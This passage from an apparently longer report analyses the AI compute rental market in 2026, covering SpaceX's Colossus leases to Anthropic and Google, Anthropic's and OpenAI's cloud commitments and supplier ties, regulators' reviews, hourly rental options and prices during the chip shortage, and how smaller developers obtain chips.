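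### Why supply a rival?

SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It had moved its training to Colossus 2, where Grok 5 was under way in May. At the end of 2025 the two sites together had about 550,000 H100e. When SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 five months later, it gave up the equivalent of more than half that capacity. This suggests that xAI had built far more than it could use.

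Bloomberg found a less flattering reason for the lease, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 contains at least three types of Nvidia chip: H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. In a training run on such a mix, the faster chips can sit idle much of the time unless engineers divide the work very carefully.

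Serving users is much easier on such a cluster because it takes only small groups of similar chips. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic intended to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The same chips could therefore be awkward for Grok's next training run and very useful to Anthropic. This would explain why the capacity was unused, which is consistent with SpaceX's account. But the lease is then poor evidence that xAI had more computing than it wanted, because xAI may have had too little of the right kind.

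Money probably mattered at least as much. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) thinks three motives probably all played a part: improving SpaceX's accounts before it sold shares to the public, a real shortage of compute, and SpaceX's skill at building data centres. (A REIT is a company that owns property and earns its income from rent.)

SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Payments of $1.25 billion a month come to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than that loss. By the third quarter, AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). About two-thirds of that came from Customer B. It was also the AI business's first profitable quarter (杨, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*).

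Before the deal, Anthropic had so little spare capacity that using Claude at busy hours used up a subscriber's limit faster. SpaceX could have refused the lease and left Anthropic to keep rationing its customers' use. That might have given Grok a few months' advantage, but Anthropic had other suppliers and was signing contracts with more. SpaceX would certainly have lost the rent, and would have delayed only one of several rivals, for an unknown length of time.

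Spare capacity explains the first lease better than it explains what followed. Between June and October the monthly fee rose about 2.5-fold, and SpaceX also agreed to supply Google. Some of the extra capacity could come from new construction, since Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. But *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November Musk was warning SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, and had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. A company with idle chips would have no reason to do that, so SpaceX was now giving up work on its own models to earn rent.

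### Who can take the chips back

The leases to Anthropic and Google did not open Colossus to the public. Both companies are among the five developers with the most computing, and Google's lease, the smaller of the two, costs $920 million a month. It runs until June 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice after December 2026. A start-up that wants a few hundred chips for a month gains nothing directly from either lease, though it may gain a little if the two companies would otherwise have outbid it elsewhere.

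SpaceX also kept the option of taking the capacity back for its own use. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short lease term "because we might need the compute back". SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily lease the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if Anthropic left.

A customer given 90 days' notice would have time to finish most training runs. The reference run takes 100 days on 29,000 chips, but Anthropic would use more chips than that. The capacity in the June terms, roughly 560,000 H100e on the assumption above, could complete the run in about five days if the chips worked well together. The customer would find it much harder to replace the chips that serve its users, because a new data centre typically takes about two years to build.

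If SpaceX used this right, it would lose a third of its revenue until it found another tenant. It might find one quickly in a shortage, but very few companies can pay $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic may well leave first. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because SpaceX's capacity is the most expensive per month and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

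The timing of that replacement is uncertain because some of Anthropic's other suppliers still have to raise money for their data centres. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend solely on AI data centres. If Musk is right, some of the new capacity will arrive late, and Anthropic will need Colossus for longer than it planned. From early 2027, SpaceX could then threaten to give notice and ask for a higher rent.

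## Anthropic and OpenAI: frontier developers that rent

Anthropic can leave its SpaceX lease at fairly short notice, but it gets most of its computing under contracts it can hardly leave. Many of their terms became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market. A company doing this in the United States must first file a prospectus describing its finances, main contracts and risks. Anthropic published the first version on 26 October and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

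The figure for Anthropic's minimum spending with Google rose with each version. In late September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a confidential draft, put it at $111.1 billion. The October version gave $114.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the first amendment raised it to $121.3 billion a week later.

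Anthropic owns very little hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its computing bill for the same six months was about 18 times as large. The hardware in Colossus cost roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $482 million would buy fewer than 14,000 chips, less than half the number the reference run needs. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

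### Minimum payments

Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms from the first amendment and averages each minimum over the life of the contract.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
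| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts regardless of how much capacity it uses. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. The Amazon contract has a similar clause.

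The averages add up to about $34 billion a year. At $2 per H100e-hour, roughly the price of a long contract in 2026, that would pay for 1.9 million H100e running all year. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using a total of 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Anthropic can end one of these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A fall in demand for Claude, a better offer from another cloud or a new training method that needs fewer chips would not release Anthropic from the contracts. As Zinner points out, though, the suppliers' right to payment doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

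The three minimums are less than a third of what Anthropic has signed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total in the amendment of 10 November as $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects about half of this to fall before the end of 2030. Part of the total is much less firm than the cloud minimums. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the previous version either depended on conditions that suppliers had yet to meet, such as finding finance or a building, or came under contracts with usable termination rights. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its data centre.

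### Ordering too much or too little

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its cloud providers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, and the three cloud minimums are more than 25 times that amount.

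Anthropic can afford its commitments for now. It expected to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before selling shares to the public. But the payments continue for many years, and Anthropic warns investors that it must increase its revenue quickly to meet them.

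Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order computing long before it knows what customers will want. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it expects to exceed the plan about nine times in ten.

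A company that plans this cautiously will usually run short of chips. Anthropic ran short in 2026, and renting more at short notice was expensive. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

By a very rough calculation, the shortage may have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion. The SpaceX lease seems to cost about $3 per H100e-hour, compared with at most $2.10 on a long contract. If Anthropic paid the same premium for all its short-term computing, long contracts would have saved it that amount and made its third quarter profitable. Even so, overpaying for a few months is much safer than owing tens of billions of dollars for chips that nobody wants to use.

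### Suppliers with several roles

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, buy its models, sell them to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. Some suppliers also offer to help Anthropic pay them. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, offers to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9% a year, a debt of $1 billion grows to more than $1.5 billion in five years.

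| Supplier | Shares and loans | Anthropic's commitment | Main condition for further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion, and up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion, and up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion | Not public |
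| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | About $161 billion in September's draft | Only for chip rent |

The table covers agreements since late 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports the Microsoft investment, which accompanied Anthropic's promise to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment returns to it as revenue, but in each row that investment would cover at most about a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay. The rest must come from customers and other investors. Supplier money matters most early on, when a developer has little revenue and few lenders would trust it.

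The suppliers' shares in Anthropic give them a reason to treat it well. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon's older loans convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the public offering price. That is more than the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon over ten years. If Amazon damaged Anthropic by withholding chips, it could lose far more on its shares than it would probably gain from its own models. Microsoft's investment is much smaller, so it has less reason to avoid harming Anthropic.

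The suppliers' shares give them little formal control. Class N shares, which mainly belong to "strategic business partners", normally carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google have also agreed to limit their holdings to 12% and 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. Amazon has more influence through its financing, which it releases $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches the capacity milestones.

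Anthropic nevertheless warns investors that the three cloud companies' interests may differ from its own. As competitors, they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and as suppliers, they could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier necessarily knows how much capacity Anthropic has ordered and when, which gives it a good idea of how fast Anthropic expects to grow.

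The contracts give Anthropic some protection if a supplier takes back chips it has promised, but much less for capacity that Anthropic has yet to order. Google can favour Gemini without breaking a contract by keeping more of next year's chips for itself or charging more for them. A supplier may also deliver late for ordinary reasons. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Anthropic could cancel a late part of its Microsoft order, but it would have to find the chips elsewhere.

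### Four kinds of chip

Anthropic protects itself mainly by using several suppliers. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It has also built software that assigns each job to a type of chip and a cloud, which it says has taken years of significant investment. If one supplier raises prices or has an outage, Anthropic can move work elsewhere.

Developers can easily shift users' requests between clouds as capacity frees up. A large training run is much harder to move, because changing chip types halfway through would require new software and lengthy debugging. Anthropic still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner in an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund that holds Anthropic shares.

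The minimum payments also make it less useful to move work between providers. If Anthropic moves work from Google to Amazon, it still owes Google the full minimum and may have to pay Amazon more. It can therefore bargain hard over new capacity but gains little by moving work off capacity it has already committed to pay for. Having four kinds of chip helps most when demand is growing fast and Anthropic keeps placing new orders.

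### Leasing whole data centres

Anthropic also wants to depend less on the cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in data centres that partners build and run for it alone. The first of these opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub names Fluidstack as one of the partners.

In an ordinary cloud contract, the supplier provides the building, power, chips and operating staff together. Anthropic Direct separates them. Anthropic reserves buildings and power early, because they take longest to arrange, and orders most of the chips later, when it knows better how many it needs and which type offers the best value.

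Anthropic gains more control over which chips it uses and keeps its competitors out of the daily running of its clusters, but it takes on risks that a cloud company would normally carry. Some of the power and data centre contracts last 20 years, while the Broadcom chip leases last five. Anthropic will therefore have to fill the same buildings with several successive generations of chips or pay for empty buildings. Some sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic must cover the fuel cost with no upper limit.

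Direct leasing will reduce Anthropic's dependence on its competitors but not end it. The capacity it has ordered jointly from Google and Broadcom uses TPUs, which Google designs. Google could no longer switch off the machines as the cloud operator, but Anthropic would still need Google for the next generation of chips. Some of Anthropic's other partners rely on outside lenders, and Anthropic warns that their capacity could cost more or never arrive if those lenders withdraw.

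### OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft

By 2023 Anthropic had both Google and Amazon as investors and suppliers. OpenAI began with only Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. A year later Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs solely for OpenAI. OpenAI could not have paid for such a machine from its revenue, which was close to zero. In exchange, Microsoft gained rights to use OpenAI's technology in its products.

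The arrangement began to constrain OpenAI after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, as OpenAI came to need computing capacity faster than Microsoft wanted to build it. The two companies loosened the arrangement in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A further change in April 2026 let OpenAI sell all its products through other clouds and made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive.

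OpenAI wanted to depend less on Microsoft, and it secured that freedom partly by placing a very large new order with the company. Microsoft was still by far its largest supplier in 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion that year and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from accounts that reached the press, not from a public filing.

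OpenAI signed with other suppliers as soon as it could. Press reports in September 2025 valued its contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years. In November 2025, it agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. In February 2026, it added $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The Microsoft and Oracle contracts alone were worth about 42 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's three minimum cloud commitments total about four times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference because OpenAI's totals may include spending it could avoid, but OpenAI clearly relied more on future growth when it signed.

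Like Anthropic, OpenAI has also started to lease data centres more directly. In January 2026 it chose SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, to build and run a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which agreed to become an OpenAI customer. OpenAI was investing in its supplier, the reverse of Google and Amazon's deals with Anthropic. A tenant may do this when it badly wants a building and the builder is short of capital.

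### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied early versions of these partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their deals. Its staff published the report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff saw three possible harms to competition: other developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, these developers might find it harder to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies might obtain sensitive technical and business information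 unavailable to their competitors.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the FTC staff's concern about information, since it lists this as a risk. The evidence on switching is mixed, because both developers now use more clouds than they did in 2024 but have also made much larger commitments to each one. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and the FTC did not order any changes.

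Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had encouraged investment across the industry. Google said that its cloud is open, unlike those of competitors that lock customers in. Anthropic had argued earlier that its investors do not reduce its independence or limit its freedom to work with others. Its later contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX support the claim that it is free to work with others.

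Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the same partnerships amounted to mergers. In 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic under merger law, and in March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft and OpenAI. The CMA thought Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing supported the decision. It stressed that the decision did not clear the partnership of all competition concerns.

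Merger law is poorly suited to these deals because it focuses on changes in who controls a company. A supplier can hold back a developer without controlling it, by offering fewer chips or worse terms. The FTC has since turned to Microsoft's wider conduct. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning competitors about Microsoft's software licences and its cloud and AI products.

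### Can newcomers take the same route?

Supporters of the rental market argue that it lets companies with good ideas but no data centres develop frontier AI. The best evidence is OpenAI and Anthropic, which overtook companies that owned far more chips.

Anthropic also used little of its investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion by autumn 2026 and still had $131 billion, so its net use of cash was about $10 billion, an amount the largest start-ups can raise. A company that had to build its own clusters would have needed far more money, and much earlier.

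But Anthropic could keep the rest of the money only because its revenue grew exceptionally fast. In 2025 its computing bill was 160% of its revenue. A newcomer whose sales grew at an ordinary rate would have to cover a gap like that for years. It would also need money for research and experiments, which cost far more than the final training run.

Credit may be harder to obtain than cash. The builder of a data centre usually borrows against the tenant's promise to pay, so lenders look closely at the tenant. They will accept a promise of several billion dollars a year from a company with Anthropic's revenue and savings. A start-up with a good research team but no product would have to pay in advance, find a guarantor or accept leftover capacity.

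A start-up could instead look for a supplier willing to invest, as OpenAI did in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023, but the owners of the chips would then help decide which newcomers get a chance. A start-up that Microsoft turns down can still approach Amazon, Google or Nvidia. A team with famous researchers will probably find a backer among them, but an unknown team, or one whose product threatens all of them, may not.

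The established developers' long contracts both hurt and help newcomers. They take capacity off the market, in some cases before anyone has built it. But they also pay for data centres that nobody would build without a committed tenant, and when the five-year chip leases end, the chips may become cheap to rent. By then the chips will be several generations behind, so a newcomer could do useful research on them but would need newer ones to match the largest training runs.

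## On-demand rental: what a customer without a long contract can get

A newcomer that can't sign a multi-year contract can still rent AI chips from the public cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the neocloud CoreWeave both publish prices and rules for such customers. In principle, a company with enough cash could book enough AWS chips for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but that would cover only about a third of the reference run.

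### Four ways to buy

On-demand customers usually rent whole servers of eight chips by the hour. CoreWeave doesn't normally interrupt an on-demand server once it is running, but it doesn't promise that one will be available when a customer asks.

Interruptible rental, or "spot", costs much less because the customer gets only chips that nobody else wants at that moment. CoreWeave can reclaim them whenever it needs them. It sends a warning, starts shutting down the customer's jobs two minutes later and removes the server within seven minutes. AWS gives two minutes' notice and Google gives 30 seconds, according to Agent Zone's *Spot Instances and Preemptible Nodes*. Spot chips suit work that engineers can easily stop and resume, such as preparing data. A large training run would have to stop and restart every time it lost a few servers.

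A short-term reservation guarantees a customer chips between two dates. AWS customers can book up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel (*Capacity Blocks for ML*), and the longest booking is 182 days (*Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*). They pay the full price in advance, at the rates listed in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Google Cloud offers similar reservations of up to 90 days (*Capacity overview*), which is 10 days too short for the 100-day reference run.

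Committed contracts offer the lowest price for chips that the provider can't take back. CoreWeave negotiates them individually, with discounts of up to 60%, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills. CoreWeave also has an intermediate option, in which the customer pays one fee to keep chips available and another for the hours it uses them. At AWS, a three-year plan cut the hourly price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, by 57% in March 2026, according to Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*. The plan doesn't guarantee that chips will be available, so a customer who wants that guarantee must reserve them separately.

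| Way of buying | Price per B200-hour | Can the provider interrupt? | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $14.38 at CoreWeave | Not normally | Account limit, if chips are free |
| Interruptible | $5.01 at CoreWeave | Yes, with up to seven minutes' notice | Separate account limit, if chips are idle |
| Short reserved block | $12.36 at AWS | Not before the end date | 512 chips per block, 2,048 per organisation |
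| Committed contract | $6.15 at AWS over three years | Depends on the contract | Negotiable |

Account limits restrict on-demand and interruptible customers further. CoreWeave sets a separate limit for each type of server in each data centre zone. A customer who asks for more gets only what remains under the limit and must open a support ticket to raise it. CoreWeave rents GB200 chips, which are Blackwells in large linked racks, only in groups of 18 servers, so a customer whose remaining limit is 17 servers gets none. Even within the limit, chips may not be available. Oracle's *Service Limits* lists a starting limit of zero GPUs for non-enterprise customers of the company's data science service, who must request an increase before they can use any.

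The newest chips are the hardest to rent without talking to a salesperson. CoreWeave does not publish an hourly price for the GB300, the successor to the GB200, and does not offer either chip on interruptible terms.

### The largest block against the reference run

An AWS block can contain up to 64 servers. An organisation can hold several blocks, but no more than 256 servers on any one date, however many accounts it has. With eight chips per server, the limits are 512 chips per block and 2,048 per organisation. AWS places the servers of a single block close together on a fast network. It doesn't promise to put separate blocks near each other, and customers can't choose where their servers go. The largest cluster a customer can count on is therefore 512 chips.

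The longest booking lasts 4,368 hours. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so one block of H100s would produce:

**512 chips × 4,368 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is about 3% of the reference run, and four blocks would reach 13%. B200s are about 2.5 times as fast, so one block of them would reach 8% and four blocks 32%.

A company could book four blocks of B200s from Amazon for 182 days without speaking to anyone there, at a cost of $111 million paid in advance. The blocks would supply about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 2 × 10^25 that, according to Belfield, OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

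A customer probably couldn't do this in practice. AWS would need to have 2,048 B200s free for half a year, and the four blocks would have to work as one cluster. AWS recommends the blocks for jobs that last days or weeks. Customers can lengthen a booking with *Extend Capacity Blocks*, but only to 182 days. At this size the reference run would take about 19 months, or just over three of the longest possible bookings in a row. The customer could book each one no more than eight weeks before it started, so it would begin the run without knowing whether it could finish.

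### Joining separate rentals

A customer can rent from several clouds at once. Completing the reference run in 182 days would take about 6,400 B200s, or 13 full AWS blocks, and AWS would supply at most four of those blocks.

The connections between sites would be far too slow for them to pool their results after every training step, as chips in one cluster do. In the trillion-parameter example described earlier, the chips pool two terabytes at each of 300,000 steps. If training takes 182 days, each step lasts about 52 seconds. The fastest dedicated line that CoreWeave sells carries 400 gigabits per second and costs $50,000 a month. It would need 40 seconds to carry the two terabytes. Unless engineers could overlap the transfer with computation, the chips would sit idle more than 40% of the time.

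Engineers can avoid most of this delay by letting each site train its own copy of the model and periodically averaging the copies. If the sites did this every 500 steps, they would exchange results about once every seven hours. The 40-second transfer would then hardly matter, and even a 10-gigabit line, at $1,250 a month, would lengthen the run by only 6%.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges because each is trained on different data, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. The sites then have to process more data to reach the same result, which uses up some of the computing the customer gained by adding sites.

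Each site must also have enough memory to hold a complete copy of the model. During training, a trillion-parameter model typically needs about 16 terabytes for its parameters and the records used to update them. A B200 has 180 gigabytes, so a site needs at least 90 of them, and in practice several hundred, because intermediate results also take up memory. A customer could therefore train this way on a few blocks of 512 chips, but not on hundreds of single servers in different cities.

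Scattered chips are more useful for reinforcement learning. A group of rented chips can download the current model, generate attempts at a task and send them back as text, which is a tiny amount of data compared with two terabytes. If the provider takes the chips back, the developer loses only the unfinished attempts.

### Renting or buying

The reference run takes 69 million H100-hours, so its cost depends heavily on the hourly price. In mid-October, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual neocloud transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

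| Price used | Per H100-hour | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand price at CoreWeave | $8.07 | $560 million |
| Reserved block at AWS in most US regions | $5.19 | $360 million |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | $245 million |
| Neocloud transaction index | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Long contract, approximate | $2.00 | $140 million |

The top two rows are hypothetical because neither company would supply 29,000 chips on those terms. CoreWeave's on-demand price is nearly three times the transaction index, so relatively few customers probably pay it for long.

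Buying 29,000 chips at about $35,000 each, the average for the hardware in Colossus, would cost just over $1 billion. The chips would also need about 42 megawatts of power, and building a new data centre for them would add about $450 million at the industry norm of roughly $11 million per megawatt. For a single run, renting is much cheaper at every price in the table.

Owning makes more sense if the developer has work for the chips after the run. Counting the cost of the data centre, but not electricity or staff, owning becomes cheaper than renting after about 13 months at AWS's block price, or just over two years at the transaction price. If the chips last five years and are always busy, 100 days of use accounts for only about $56 million of their purchase price. A frontier developer can keep them busy with experiments and serving users, but a start-up that plans only one big run would have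 no work for them afterwards.

The same arithmetic explains why providers prefer long contracts. A customer who rents an H100 for 100 days at $2.74 an hour pays about $6,600, less than a fifth of what the chip cost. The provider must then recover the rest from other customers before newer chips make this one less valuable. It can easily rent a single server to someone else, but may struggle to find a new customer for 29,000 chips.

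### The shortage of 2026

Rental prices had been falling before the shortage. In June 2025, AWS cut its on-demand price for H100s by up to 45%, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Epoch AI considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the 30% rise that followed in early 2026.

Posted prices rose further during the year. AWS raised the hourly rate for a reserved server with eight H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. A second increase in July brought the rate to $47.76, 38% above the original price, the Miami Herald reported. CoreWeave's hourly price for eight B200s rose 67%, from $68.80 earlier in 2026 to $115.04. Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% in October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute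 Prices By Up To 21%*.

Customers willing to pay these prices couldn't always get chips. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had no capacity left to sell for 2026 and very little for 2027. *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (Collins, 2026) reports that Amazon already planned to invest about $220 billion that year and that Jassy thought it could sensibly invest much more. AWS keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, but Jassy said it had "largely sold out all the big chunks", according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. The on-demand reserve may also be small, since InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers who discussed Jassy's remarks had trouble getting ordinary servers on demand, at AWS and elsewhere.

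Some sellers also demanded longer commitments. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera insures customers against paying for cloud capacity they don't use, said in December that access to Nvidia's B300 chip required a two-year contract with 25–30% paid in advance. Khanna has a financial interest in customers worrying about such terms, and *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) doesn't identify the providers that impose them. CoreWeave publishes an on-demand price of $18.80 an hour for the B300, but that doesn't guarantee it has any available to rent.

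Even developers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly sought small data centres, of 20–30 megawatts, while they waited for much bigger projects (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). By Epoch AI's power figures, 25 megawatts can run about 12,000 Blackwell chips, or 30,000 H100e, which is almost exactly what the reference run needs. A site that OpenAI would use as a stopgap could be a newcomer's entire training cluster, so newcomers are now competing with OpenAI for the same buildings.

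The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, however, describes a sudden excess of supply that built up over a few weeks. Musk's explanation, in early December, was that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks but falling for smaller systems that don't need them. The line between large and small is somewhat unclear. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that prices are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, but also that customers who want 1,024 or more can't find enough even at a premium.

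Musk's company rents out the kind of cluster that he says is getting more expensive, so he has a financial interest in this account. But his account fits Jassy's remark about big chunks, and it would explain how servers could go unsold in a shortage. Rental prices for individual chips show no clear trend. In the last full week of November, the B200's price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

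### What firms below the frontier do

Cohere, a Canadian language model developer, decided not to depend on hourly rental. In October 2026 it signed a $525.6 million contract with Boost Run, a neocloud founded two years earlier. The contract covers each rack of chips for about five years from the date Cohere accepts delivery. Cohere expects to accept the first racks in the second quarter of 2027. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports that Cohere can prepay part of the price. If Boost Run hasn't delivered a minimum amount by 15 July 2027, Cohere can end the contract and get its prepayment back.

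The companies haven't disclosed the number of chips. The total works out at exactly $12,000 an hour for five years, enough to rent 6,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. If Cohere used all of them only for the reference run, it would take about 16 months. So even a five-year commitment of half a billion dollars probably doesn't buy a cluster that could complete the run in a competitive time, though it does provide steady capacity for smaller models and for serving customers.

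Cohere also takes a risk on its supplier, Boost Run. Boost Run's revenue in its most recent quarter was $31 million, and the contract would add an average of $26 million a quarter. A supplier that small needs the customer's advance payments to buy equipment, so it may no longer have the money if Cohere is owed a refund.

Thomson Reuters, the information company, needed far fewer chips because it started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Thomson Reuters then trained the model further on legal, tax and journalistic work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report that the team never had more than 368 B200s. The final run for the larger of its two models lasted three weeks and cost under $450,000.

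Even with all 368 chips at 40% utilisation, that run would have used less than 0.7% as much computing as the reference run. It probably used fewer chips. At the late-November price of $9.52 per chip-hour, $450,000 would rent only about 94 B200s for three weeks, so the team either left most of its chips for other work or paid a far lower rate.

On the team's own tests, the larger Thomson model averaged 78.5%, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many of those tests cover the legal work that Thomson was trained for. In coding it scored 39.9%, below both Opus 4.8 and the original Qwen. Chen and colleagues argue that many institutions could develop competitive models of their own this way. The results support that claim for specialised work, but the method depends on Alibaba or another large developer continuing to release strong models.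 A company that uses it needs only hundreds of chips because another developer has already trained the starting model on a much larger cluster.

### Will open markets widen access?

Optimists about the rental market expect competition to bring in smaller developers, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. The sample of advertised H100 prices in October included 34 providers, and Boost Run signed a half-billion-dollar contract within two years of its founding. Insurance like Archera's may also help by letting a small company sign a longer contract at a lower price and recover part of the cost if it can't use all the chips. The company would still need to make a large upfront payment.

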